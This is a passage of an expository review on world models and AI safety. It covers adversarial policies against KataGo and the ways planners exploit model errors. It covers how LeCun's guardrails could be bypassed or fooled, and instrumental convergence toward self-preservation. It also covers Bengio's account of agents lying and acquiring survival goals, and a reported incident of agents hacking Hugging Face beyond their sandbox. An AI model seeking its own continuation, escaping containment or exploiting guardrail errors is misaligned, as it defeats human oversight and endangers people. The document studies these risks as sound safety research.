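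A second task was to forecast whether the agent would stand on a randomly chosen blue square within five steps. Plans helped here too, but the internal activity of DRC and IMPALA did not, probably because the square never affected their reward, so they didn't need to represent it. The researchers had, however, trained the planners' world models to reproduce the whole picture, including the square. MuZero's original design doesn't do that, so its rollouts could also have left the square out.

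These results favour explicit planning, but Chung and colleagues got better forecasts from simulation than from the planners' own plans. They trained a world model alongside DRC and IMPALA and ran each agent inside it for five steps. An accurate model of the game was enough to predict these agents, even though they never used it to choose their actions.

The comparison changed when the model was poor. The researchers tried a much smaller model, a game that ignored a quarter of the agent's moves at random, and a game that displayed the agent up to one step from its true position. Action forecasts based on plans generally lost less accuracy than those based on simulation. A planner with a bad model still tends to follow its plan, whereas a simulated agent that receives distorted pictures may do things it would never do in the real game. For the blue square, neither method was consistently better.

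A plan from a bad model can therefore predict well what the agent will try but predict poorly what will happen. Someone supervising a robot needs good predictions of both. The study also covers only one game and forecasts five steps ahead, and its tests with poor models used a single trained agent of each kind.

### Why long forecasts fail

Small errors compound quickly. If a model predicts each step correctly with probability p, and the errors are independent, it predicts all T steps correctly with probability pᵀ.

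| Chance that each step is right | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

To forecast ten times further ahead with the same reliability, the model has to make about a tenth as many errors per step. The 87% in Sokoban corresponds to about 97% per action. At that rate, a forecast of 20 actions would be entirely correct 57% of the time, and one of 100 actions only 6%. Cui and colleagues also proved a limit on planning regret that grows in proportion to the length of the plan.

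In practice, errors are rarely independent. One mistake can take a rollout into unfamiliar states, where the model makes more mistakes. In some systems, though, errors fade. A ball settles at the bottom of a bowl wherever it starts, so a mistake about its starting position doesn't change the prediction of where it ends up. An observer also seldom needs every step to be right. Someone predicting whether a robot will enter a room may not need to know which side of the corridor it will use.

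#### Replanning helps the agent more than the observer

Each new observation helps the agent correct its course but may also lead it to abandon the plan that the observer read.

In the earlier slippery-floor example, the original plan was right about where the agent would end up but wrong about the state after the first step and about the second action. Replanning tends to make the outcome more predictable and the route less so, which means that predicting the outcome correctly doesn't help much if the danger lies along the route.

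Plans can change even when nothing goes wrong. A planner that always looks ten steps ahead reaches one step further each time it replans, which may reveal a better option. Random sampling can also produce a different plan from the same situation. Chung and colleagues note that MuZero runs a new search at every step, so it may not follow the rollout it visited most.

An observer could try to forecast the replanning by running the whole planner at each simulated step, but that takes much more computation. V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot-arm planner, needed 16 seconds to choose one action, so simulating ten decisions would take nearly three minutes. If the observer uses the agent's own model to simulate the environment, the forecast will also leave out the surprises that would make the agent change its plan.

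### MuZero's model is worst for unfamiliar behaviour

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how well MuZero's model predicts reward. The researchers trained 80 agents in total on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing Breakout. The predictions were almost perfect one or two steps ahead, but they got steadily worse over the five to ten steps that the model was trained to cover, even for the agents' own behaviour.

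The researchers then ranked every possible short sequence of actions by how likely the agent was to choose it. The model's error grew as the sequences became less likely. In the cart and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training also misjudged the better policies that the same agents learned later. If an observer saved a copy of the model while the agent kept learning, the copy would become a less and less reliable guide to the agent.

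MuZero normally avoids the worst of these errors because its learned policy steers the search towards familiar actions. To see how much this mattered, He and colleagues gave every action equal priority and estimated values by random play inside the model. The search then failed completely on the spacecraft task and Breakout. It worked somewhat on the cart task, but much less well than the same search with the true rules.

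These results matter less for ordinary forecasting, because the agent's model is best at predicting what the agent usually does. They matter more for questions such as "What would have happened if it had braked?" or "What will it do in a building it has never seen?", which are often the ones a safety engineer needs to answer. He et al. studied only MuZero on tasks without randomness, and they suggest that models trained to reconstruct images might generalise better.

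### How planners exploit mistakes

A model can be right on average and still be wrong about the plan a planner selects. Suppose every plan is worth 10 points, and the model's estimates have random errors that average zero, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, and that estimate is probably too high.

| Plans compared | Average predicted value of the selected plan | Its real value |
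|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 10 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 13.2 | 10 |

More search makes the forecast more optimistic without making the plan better. Decision theorists call this the optimiser's curse, and model exploitation is a severe form of it. In the example, the errors are only noise and don't harm the agent. In a real environment, a plan may look good because the model fails to predict a collision, and a planner that searches widely is more likely to find such a plan. Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom agent found this kind of error in its model.

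Average prediction error on recorded data is therefore a poor measure of how far to trust a plan. The recorded data comes from ordinary behaviour, while the planner selects for unusual errors. Rerunning the plan in the same model doesn't help, because it repeats the same mistake.

Designers can reduce exploitation of the model's errors by keeping the agent close to behaviour the model has seen, as MuZero's policy does. This also limits the agent's ability to find better plans than those it already knows, as shown by He et al. Dreamer collects new data as the agent acts, which corrects a mistake only after the agent has made it.

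Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026) found in *False Prophets* that attackers can mislead AI agents by making the agents' world models mispredict.

### Superhuman Go programs still lose to strange strategies

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, searches with the exact rules of the game, so it never mispredicts what a move does to the board. It still loses badly to opponents that play in ways that were rare in its training, and these losses must come from errors in the rest of the planner rather than in its model of the game.

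In the best-known attack, the opponent gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced this attack, and its adversary won even when KataGo used up to ten million steps of search per move. An expert Go player who co-wrote the paper learned to beat several superhuman programs in the same way without a computer. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists Leela Zero and FineArt among the other programs with this weakness.

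Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developers had added ring positions to its training. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary, but a retrained one beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games, even at 65,536 search steps per move. Another adversary, which gets KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason, won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 steps.
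- The researchers alternated between training an attacker and training a defender, for nine rounds. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the final defender's compute, then beat it in 81% of games at 512 steps.
- They built a Go program on a transformer, in case the convolutional network was the cause. It lost to ring attacks too.

The defences made attacks harder, especially when the program searched more deeply. KataGo has since adopted transformer networks, and AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports that these networks misread fewer complicated fights. But the earlier networks were vulnerable despite being very strong in ordinary games, and nobody appears to have published a test of the transformer networks against newly trained adversaries.

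KataGo's mistake is in evaluating positions. When it stops searching and estimates who is winning, it misjudges whether the ring is safe. An observer who read its plan would see legal moves with correctly predicted effects, along with the same wrong assessment. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is responsible, because a program that plays only against itself may never have to learn about such positions.

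The attack also depends on KataGo being predictable. When the adversary searches, it uses a copy of KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Being able to forecast an agent's actions is as useful to an opponent as to its supervisor, and it did not help anyone notice the weakness before the adversary found it.

### Plans inside model-free agents

The internal activity of DRC, the model-free Sokoban agent, helped Chung and colleagues only moderately in predicting its behaviour. Later studies of the same design suggest that this was due more to how they read the activity than to the agent lacking a plan.

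Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes to read, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Together these directions formed a map of the agent's intended route. The map often had gaps, but it usually connected boxes to targets. It grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and it became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait before moving.

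They also tested whether changing the plan would change the agent's behaviour. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then edited the network's activity to mark the short route as unused and direct the agent down the long one. Edits to the last layer made the agent itself take the long route in 98.8% of cases and push a box along the long route in 80.6%. Edits in random directions succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases, respectively, so the agent does act on the information the probe reads.

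In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the plan without probes. DRC's internal activity consists of 96 grids, called channels, that line up with the board. In 59 of these, high activity on a square means that the agent or a box will move from there in a particular direction. Some of them predict moves more than ten steps ahead. When the researchers erased what the 59 channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels the agent solved dropped by 57.6%. When they did the same to the other 37, it dropped by 10.5%.

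They also found part of a world model. Some of the network's weights extend a route by one square in the direction of movement, so they encode how each action changes a position. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a blocked route and removes it. The researchers understood this well enough to alter it. By making the route-extending weights 40% stronger, they got an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards to solve a 40-by-40 board.

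An agent can therefore plan and predict without a component labelled as a planner or a world model. But reading DRC's plan took several teams years of work on one game, even with the help of a network layout that matches the board. An explicit planner saves most of that work. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in a less tidy environment.

### Do all capable agents contain a world model?

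*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, even if nobody built one in. It also gives a procedure for recovering that model from the agent's choices alone.

In this procedure, an observer gives the agent either-or goals and records which option it pursues. Suppose the observer wants to know how often a sticky door opens when a robot pushes it. The robot must push the door 50 times and can aim for either at most 20 openings or more than 20. A competent robot will choose the likelier option. The observer can then repeat the test with other cutoffs and estimate the probability that the door opens from where the robot's choice switches.

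The theorem applies to an environment with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe and reach from one another, and with rules that don't change. The agent must handle goals with up to n steps, called subgoals. For each goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the error in the recovered probability P̂ satisfies

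|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a door that opens half the time and a perfect agent (δ = 0), goals made up of 51 subgoals guarantee an error of at most 0.1. Reducing that limit to 0.01 takes 5,001 subgoals. An agent with a 50% failure rate needs about twice as many subgoals for the same guarantee. Even an unreliable agent must therefore have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. For agents that almost never fail, the error shrinks faster than this formula implies.

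The guarantee is weakest for rare events. If an action causes an accident 1% of the time, then with a perfect agent and 51 subgoals the guarantee limits the error to about 0.02. That is twice the risk itself, so the recovered model could put the risk at zero. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent may not have to learn unlikely transitions at all.

They also proved that the result fails for agents that care only about the next state. Such an agent can do its task perfectly even though its choices carry no information about the environment's probabilities. In a small experiment with 20 states and five actions, they recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals and so didn't meet the theorem's requirements. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments the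 agent can only partly observe and to agents that act with some randomness. The extended version also applies to agents that are less general, because it needs only goals with two alternatives.

If the theorem applies to the agents people want to build, all of those agents have a world model, and they differ in how easily people can get at it and whether the agent uses it to choose. An observer can run an explicit model straight away, but recovering an implicit one takes a long series of questions, and the agent has to do its best on every one. An agent that deliberately failed at some goals would break the theorem's assumption. Richens and colleagues also stress that they proved only that the agent's policy contains the information, not that the agent plans with it.

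The theorem offers a way to forecast the behaviour of model-free agents. An observer could recover a model from the agent and then run the agent inside it, much as Chung and colleagues ran DRC and IMPALA inside a model they had trained separately. Nobody has shown that this works outside very small environments. The method would also predict the agent's behaviour only for the goals the observer gives it, and a deployed agent may be pursuing a goal slightly different from the one its designers intended.

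## Does a separately specified objective make an agent controllable?

A separate objective lets people see and change what an agent is pursuing. That makes the agent controllable only if the objective also scores plans correctly, including the strange ones that a powerful planner will find. LeCun has described the separation in detail but has written little about how to get the scores right.

### LeCun's architecture

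LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposed an agent with six modules:

- Perception estimates the current state of the world.
- The world model, a JEPA, predicts the states that a sequence of actions would lead to.
- The cost module gives each state a single number, which is higher for worse states.
- The actor searches for the sequence with the lowest total cost, executes the first action or first few, and plans again.
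- A short-term memory stores states and their costs.
- The configurator adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

The cost of a state s is

C(s) = Σᵢ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) + Σⱼ vⱼ TCⱼ(s)

The terms ICᵢ make up the intrinsic cost, which the designers fix in advance. The terms TCⱼ make up the critic, which learns from the stored states to predict future intrinsic cost, much as Dreamer's critic estimates future reward. The configurator sets the weights u and v, which lets the agent focus on different subgoals at different times.

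LeCun suggests that a robot's intrinsic cost could include terms for excessive force, dangerous heat and low energy reserves, as well as social terms that make people's praise rewarding and their pain unpleasant. He argues that neither learning nor outside intervention should change the intrinsic cost, because the agent's behaviour could then drift in a bad direction.

LeCun's slides for an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, *World Models*, show a simpler version with a task cost for the goal and guardrail costs for safety. In one diagram the agent plans a trip from a New York office to Paris, choosing an airport and a taxi at one level and finer movements at another. Each level has its own guardrails.

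### What "safe by design" covers

In a February 2025 talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun called for systems that are "controllable and safe by design not by fine-tuning", in contrast to language models, which learn safe behaviour through extra training. He went further in a February 2026 post, reproduced in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom*, writing that engineers should design AI systems so that "they can do nothing else but fulfilling the goals we give them", and that those goals must include guardrails. At Brown, he added that choosing an action without being able to predict its consequences "might be dangerous" (Brown University, 2026).

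A separately specified objective has an advantage over a language model's learned tendency to refuse harmful requests, which may fail on a request unlike those in training. A planner applies its guardrail objective to every plan it considers, and engineers can read a hand-written guardrail, increase its weight and rerun the planner without retraining the world model.

But the 2022 design leaves ways around the guardrails. Planning is slow and occupies the agent's only world model, so LeCun also gives the actor a reactive mode. In this mode, a policy trained to imitate the planner's choices acts directly, without using the world model or the cost module, so no guardrail checks its actions before the agent takes them. The configurator can also disable a fixed guardrail by setting its weight to zero.

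A guardrail cost is also weaker than a rule, because the planner adds it to the task cost, and a large enough gain on the task can outweigh it. If the system *must* respect its guardrails, as LeCun writes in his post, the planner has to discard any plan that breaks one, however well that plan does on the task.

Engineers could fix all of these problems by checking reactive actions too, locking the weights and using hard limits. None of these fixes would help if the guardrail's estimate of harm were wrong.

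### A guardrail that selects the harmful plan

Suppose a planner ranks plans by

score = task cost + 10 × estimated harm

and selects the lowest score. It has two plans to choose from.

| Plan | Task cost | True harm | Estimated harm | Score | Score if the estimate were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Harmful | 0 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 100 |

The planner selects the harmful plan because the estimate of harm is a hundred times too low. The search finds the lowest score, nobody has tampered with the objective, and the guardrail has its full weight. The architecture guarantees that the agent pursues its score, but not that the score matches what people care about.

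A hard limit wouldn't have helped. If the planner rejected every plan with an estimated harm above 1, this plan would still pass, because its estimate was 0.1. Any weight above 20 would have prevented this choice, but with an estimate of 0.01 the weight would have to exceed 200, and with an estimate of zero no weight would be enough. Large weights also magnify false alarms. A weight of 200 adds 10 points to the score of a harmless plan with an estimated harm of 0.05, so the agent may refuse useful work.

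The error could occur because the world model predicts the wrong state, the latent state leaves out a person, or the part that estimates harm misjudges a correctly predicted state. Someone who read only the objective would not notice any of these problems.

As with the optimiser's curse, a planner that searches more is more likely to find such errors. Suppose one candidate plan in 10,000 is harmful but looks safe and scores well. A planner that compares 100 independent candidates has a 1% chance of finding one. V-JEPA 2-AC compared 8,000 candidates for each action in its timed test, which would raise the chance to about 55% if they were independent.

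### Does intelligence bring a drive to dominate?

LeCun is also confident because of where he thinks dangerous goals would come from. *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American essay he co-wrote, compares intelligence to horns or sharp claws because it helps an animal get what it wants without determining what that is. Evolution gave animals their survival instincts, and AI systems have not been through natural selection.

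The neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins makes a similar argument from anatomy. In *A Thousand Brains*, he distinguishes the old brain, which supplies hunger, fear and the drive to survive, from the new brain, or neocortex, which builds models of the world. According to *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, Hawkins accepts that AI carries risks but denies that they are existential, because machines would get only the parts of the brain that people chose to give them.

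This seems right about a world model on its own, since learning to predict what happens when a cup falls gives a system no reason to want power. But LeCun's agent also has an intrinsic cost, which he compares to the amygdala, part of what Hawkins calls the old brain. LeCun's examples of what it might measure include pain and hunger. Hawkins's reassurance applies only to systems built without such a part.

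An agent might also protect itself without any drive to do so. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee. It can't do that if someone switches it off, so staying on helps it do its job. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because the same means, such as staying switched on and gaining resources, are useful for very different goals.

In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador objected that killing the person at the switch is not the best plan, since other people would retaliate against any robot that was not omnipotent. This is a good answer for today's robots, but it relies on the robot being weak, so it becomes less reassuring as robots become more capable.

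### Byrnes's reply

The most detailed response to LeCun's proposal is *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) by Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI. Byrnes accepts that the architecture might lead to powerful AI, but he objects that nobody knows what to put in the intrinsic cost.

He starts with the drives LeCun lists. An agent that avoids "hunger", meaning a low battery, has a reason to make sure people can't stop it from recharging. Pain and curiosity create similar reasons to gain control. Removing these three drives wouldn't solve the problem, since an agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell also creates reasons to gain control.

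Kindness would therefore have to come from other terms, which LeCun describes only in a few phrases, such as feeling good "when perceiving joy in nearby humans". Byrnes tries to work out how an engineer could build them. In his proposal, people watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot. A network learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings, and the engineers then freeze it and install it in the intrinsic cost.

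The network has to recognise human welfare, but it learns from examples collected early on, when the robot can do very little. Later the robot may be able to create situations unlike any of those examples. Byrnes imagines people strapped to beds on heroin drips, delirious and grateful. They look happy, praise the machine and feel no pain, so the network might give the scene its highest score. He is illustrating how such a score can fail, and doesn't predict that an agent would do this.

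The critic adds a second possible source of error. It learns from costs the agent has already experienced, but it must then estimate the costs of plans far outside that experience, such as using a technology the agent has just invented.

In both cases, the agent's search makes the problem worse. An agent rewarded for watching films of happy people might start editing films and discover that certain odd textures raise its score higher than any real person could. When it searches for plans, it will likewise favour those that the critic wrongly rates as excellent. This is model exploitation again, with the error now in the objective. Fixing the intrinsic cost in advance stops it drifting, but any mistakes in it remain while the planner gets better at finding them.

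LeCun's paper sets out a research vision and only sketches each module, but Byrnes thinks the missing detail matters more in the module that specifies the objective. If researchers finish the other modules first, they could know how to build capable agents that care nothing for people before they know how to build ones that do care. He considered penalising plans that take the agent into unfamiliar situations, but expects the obvious versions of this penalty to stop the agent from learning or inventing anything new.

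His argument is strongest for agents with broad goals and a great deal of freedom. A factory robot doesn't need a theory of human welfare, because its guardrail can limit force and speed near people, and sensors can measure both. Several of LeCun's examples are of this kind. A guardrail becomes harder to specify as "harm" includes more things that no sensor measures, such as deception or slow damage to someone's health.

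### What does the cost module take as input?

The first commenter on Byrnes's post objected that the intrinsic cost wouldn't process raw video. LeCun's paper supports this, describing the cost's input as a state from the perception module or one predicted by the world model. This should help in some ways, since a latent state may represent a person as one thing across many camera angles, and odd textures in a film might have less effect.

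Byrnes replied that this might reduce one of his two problems but wouldn't remove either, and that it creates new ones. People can label a video frame as good or bad, but they can't easily label a list of latent numbers when they don't know what the numbers mean. The latent state also changes as the agent learns, while the intrinsic cost has to stay the same.

For example, suppose the guardrail uses the latent number z₁, which is high when a person is close. After more training, z₁ tracks the brightness of the room and z₂ tracks the person. The guardrail's code is unchanged, but it now responds to brightness instead of people. Nothing in JEPA training prevents this, because swapping two latent numbers everywhere, and adjusting the networks to match, leaves the prediction loss the same. In practice the meanings would probably shift gradually, which is harder to notice than a sudden swap.

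Freezing the encoder, as in V-JEPA 2-AC, keeps the meanings of its representations stable, but it also prevents the agent from learning to perceive anything new. Retraining the guardrail after every change to the encoder would avoid that limit, but the guardrail would no longer be immutable.

Roman Leventov, another AI safety researcher, suggested changes to H-JEPA, LeCun's hierarchical version of JEPA, that might address the problems Byrnes raised (*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, 2023). In the comments on Byrnes's post, he treats immutability as a matter of degree. The intrinsic cost could change very slowly and under supervision, and the world model could learn slowly enough for the critic, the monitoring tools and people's understanding to keep up. He thought the higher levels of the world model might have to stay almost unchanged for five years at a time. Separate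 networks could translate the world model's latent states into text.

An agent that barely revises its picture of the world for five years would be easier to supervise, but it would give up much of its ability to adapt quickly to new situations, which is how the slides from Brown define intelligence. The translation networks would also face the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because they could learn to produce text that people find convincing, whether or not it is accurate.

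Leventov's follow-up, *Aligning an H-JEPA agent via training*, explores training the agent on plans from a language-model system that already behaves ethically. He later conceded that there was little reason to do this, because anyone who had such a system could use it directly, and it would be easier to interpret than the H-JEPA agent.

### What LeCun has answered

Byrnes invited LeCun to explain what he had in mind for the intrinsic cost. LeCun doesn't appear to have replied to him, though he has often answered the general worry. In an interview reposted by AIPressRoom, he dismissed the idea that intelligent systems will want to dominate people, saying "We'll design them not to," which leaves open Byrnes's question of how to do that.

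In *Facebook's Yann LeCun*, Axios asked LeCun about a harder case, in which a trading program told to maximise returns buys up food and then destroys the rest of the world's supply. LeCun answered that laws already restrain companies that only want profit, and that people would learn to build reliable AI over time, as they learned to build aircraft that don't crash. He was still using the aircraft comparison in October 2026, when he said in Seoul that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

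Aircraft are a reasonable model for safe engineering, but they became safe through decades of testing and accident investigation. The comparison therefore supports testing guardrails thoroughly, but not the claim that a system is safe by construction. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) goes further and argues that near-total control of generally intelligent agents is impossible even in principle, and that people can at most expect behaviour that almost everyone finds acceptable almost all the time. The argument relies on an analogy with living creatures, so it falls well short of a proof.

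In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling them to. LeCun blamed badly designed sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain the agents, and said, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). If he is right, the agents did what they were asked and were still unsafe. They were not built to his design, so the incident isn't evidence against it, but it does show how much of his safety claim depends on the guardrails.

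### Should AI have goals at all?

LeCun wrote his February 2026 post in response to Yoshua Bengio. At a summit in Delhi, Bengio had called for systems that understand and predict the world without goals or intentions, according to Aktagon's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Their predictions, like the laws of physics, wouldn't depend on who benefits, and people would decide how to use them.

"I completely disagree with the whole premise," LeCun replied. He doesn't think any system can do anything useful without an objective. He agrees with Bengio that language models are intrinsically unsafe, but says this is because they have no objectives and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text.

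In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio says he thinks AI agents do have goals and describes how they get them. Models first learn to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals of their own. Reinforcement learning then rewards them for completing tasks and pleasing human raters, and afterwards they behave as if the rewards were still coming. Many of the resulting goals are implicit, so no one wrote them down. Bengio writes that "nobody gives the system that survival goal", but it can follow from almost any other goal because staying in operation is a step towards most of them.

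Bengio's argument is more convincing for current language models. LeCun's description fits a model that has only learned to imitate text, but today's agents have also been trained extensively by trial and error. LeCun said in Seoul that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, which is somewhat at odds with calling them intrinsically unsafe. However, reducing dangerous answers is a much lower standard than guaranteeing safety.

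Part of the disagreement is about the word "objective". A weather model is trained to reduce its errors, but in use it has no goal of changing the weather. If a training objective counts, Bengio's predictor has one too, and LeCun's remark is no objection to it. If only goals of changing the world count, a system without them can still be useful, as weather models are.

LeCun and Bengio both prefer goals that people can see to goals hidden in a network's weights, but they still disagree about agents that choose actions by their results. LeCun thinks engineers can write the goal and its guardrails well enough to make such agents safe. Bengio expects dangerous subgoals to arise from almost any goal once the agent is good enough at planning. *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025) proposes using predictors without goals to monitor agents that have them. In the worked example,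 they disagree about whether the estimate of harm can stay accurate while the planner searches harder for plans that get past it.

### Has anyone tested such a guardrail?

No one appears to have published a test of LeCun's guardrails in a capable, general-purpose agent. AMI Labs states that its agents will plan "subject to safety guardrails" in areas such as healthcare and industrial control. In his slides from April 2026, LeCun describes guardrails as part of the design but reports no test of them. V-JEPA 2-AC, the most advanced robot planner he presents there, ranks plans only by their distance from the goal and has no term for harm.

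Researchers have tested the idea on a small scale. SafeDreamer, a 2023 agent by Weidong Huang and colleagues, adds a learned safety cost to a Dreamer-style world model, and it almost entirely avoided hazards in simulated navigation tasks. During training, the agent receives a signal from the simulator whenever it does something unsafe, so the designers don't have to define harm or work out how to recognise it. A test of Byrnes's objection would train the guardrail on ordinary situations, then let the planner search more and more extensively in unfamiliar ones, and count how often a truly harmful plan got the best score.

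## Can a world model be used to check another system's actions?

World models have worked as checkers when engineers knew the hazard in advance and the setting resembled the model's training data. In these checks, a robot's policy, a language model or a human operator proposes an action, the world model forecasts the result, and a rule allows or blocks the action. Developers can also run the forecasts as a test before deployment.

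Checking actions is easier than planning them because a checker has to recognise bad actions but doesn't have to find good ones. Engineers can also attach a checker to an agent that has no world model of its own.

### Latent safety filters

A useful check has to intervene while the failure can still be prevented. Suppose a trolley is rolling towards the edge of a platform, and at each time step it can reduce its speed by 1 metre per step. From 4 metres away at a speed of 3, it can brake to 2, 1 and then 0, and stop 1 metre from the edge. From 2 metres away at the same speed, it is still on the platform but will go over the edge even if it brakes at every step.

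Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, finds these doomed states. It gives each state s a margin ℓ(s), which is negative once the system has failed, and a value

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(s′) }

where s′ is the state that follows action a. V is the smallest margin the system will reach if it does its best from now on. With distance from the edge as the margin, V is 1 for the first trolley and −1 for the second.

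Engineers usually write the margin and the dynamics by hand, which is practical when safety depends on distance but not when it depends on whether sweets spill. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) learned both from data. A world model predicts the next latent state, and a classifier trained on images labelled "safe" or "failed" supplies the margin. If a proposed action leads to a state whose value is above a threshold, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, a second policy, trained inside the world model to keep the value high, takes over.

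The first test used a simulated car with a known exact solution. Working from images, the filter wrongly classified 0.3% of states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. It kept the car safe in 240 of 250 trials that began in states where escape was possible, compared with 246 for a filter given the car's exact position.

In a harder simulation, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. The acting policy was a Dreamer agent that had been penalized during training for knocking blocks over. The table gives percentages of 50 trials. The risk filter is an older method that estimates each action's probability of failure and rejects the action if that probability is above a set limit.

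| Controller | Lifted the block safely | Knocked a block over | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer alone | 64 | 36 | 0 |
| With risk filter, limit 0.1 | 68 | 28 | 4 |
| With risk filter, limit 0.05 | 8 | 22 | 70 |
| With latent safety filter | 80 | 20 | 0 |

The latent safety filter did best, but it still let the robot knock a block over in one trial in five. It also used the same world model as Dreamer, so neither the agent nor the filter would have detected a hazard missing from that model.

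The test on a real robot arm used an open bag of Skittles. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings, of which 1,000 showed random movements, 150 showed clean lifts and 150 showed spills. A policy that had learned to lift the bag by the wrong end spilled sweets in 11 of 15 trials. With the filter, it spilled them in 4, and in 3 of those it dropped a single Skittle. The filter also stopped a human operator from jerking the bag upwards, and it didn't interfere with a policy that already lifted the bag well.

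Nakamura and colleagues then tested the filter under new conditions. It still worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from bags of Classic and Peanut M&Ms, which are stiffer and move in ways the world model wasn't trained on. This gap in the training data made the filter too permissive. In the car simulation, a gap had made the filter too cautious, because a model trained without right turns classified states as unrecoverable when a right turn would have saved the car. Engineers therefore can't assume that a checker will be too cautious, rather than too permissive, in situations missing from its training data.

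The filter also needs examples of the failure it is meant to prevent. Collecting these is acceptable when the failure involves sweets, but not when it involves injuries. Each new hazard also normally requires training a new value function. *AnySafe* (2025) addresses this by training the filter on many possible constraints, so that while the robot is running, a user can show the filter an image of the situation to avoid.

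### SafeDreamer's limit on cost

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) uses its learned safety cost to build the check into the agent. One version plans at run time by simulating many action sequences and keeping those whose predicted cost is below a limit. If it keeps enough of them, it ranks them by reward. If not, it ranks every sequence by cost to look for the least dangerous one. A high reward can't offset a predicted cost above the limit, whereas it can offset a guardrail cost.

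Another version trains a policy inside the world model to maximise

reward − λ × (cost − limit)

The multiplier λ rises while the cost is above the limit and falls when it is below, so nobody has to guess the right weight in advance. On five simulated navigation tasks with camera input, this version earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier world-model agent, with 94.3% less cost. This version doesn't plan at run time, so the result measures how well the agent learned to be safe, not how well a check blocks bad actions.

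A planner that used the exact simulator instead of a learned model still struggled among moving obstacles. It planned only a short way ahead and had no estimate of the danger beyond that. A checker therefore needs some estimate of long-term danger even when its short-term predictions are perfect. Huang and colleagues also found that SafeDreamer's safety depended heavily on the reconstruction loss and the size of the latent state. This fits the earlier point that a guardrail can't use information the latent state has discarded.

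### Testing robots in generated video

Before deploying a robot, developers can test its policy in video generated by a world model. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this with Veo 2, a video generator they trained further on robot data (*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, 2025). The model receives the current camera images and the robot's intended movements, and generates what the robot's four cameras will show. The policy responds to those images with its next movements, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. People then watch the video and mark the attempt as a success or a failure.

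The simulator's predictions were compared with more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots. Across eight versions of the policy and 80 combinations of scene and instruction, the simulator ranked the versions accurately, and predicted success rose roughly in line with real success. But the predicted success rates were too low, so a developer could use the simulator to choose the best version but not to learn how often it would fail.

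The researchers also edited the scenes to add things the policy had not seen in training. For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object to pick up would affect performance most, followed by a new background and then extra objects on the table. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, though over only a few conditions. The videos also showed why some attempts failed. For example, when told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the policy reached for a more familiar banana.

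To test safety, Choromanski and colleagues generated scenes with hazards that would be risky to stage. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand on the way. When told to close a laptop, it shut the lid on a pair of scissors. The real robot did the same things when the researchers set up both scenes with props.

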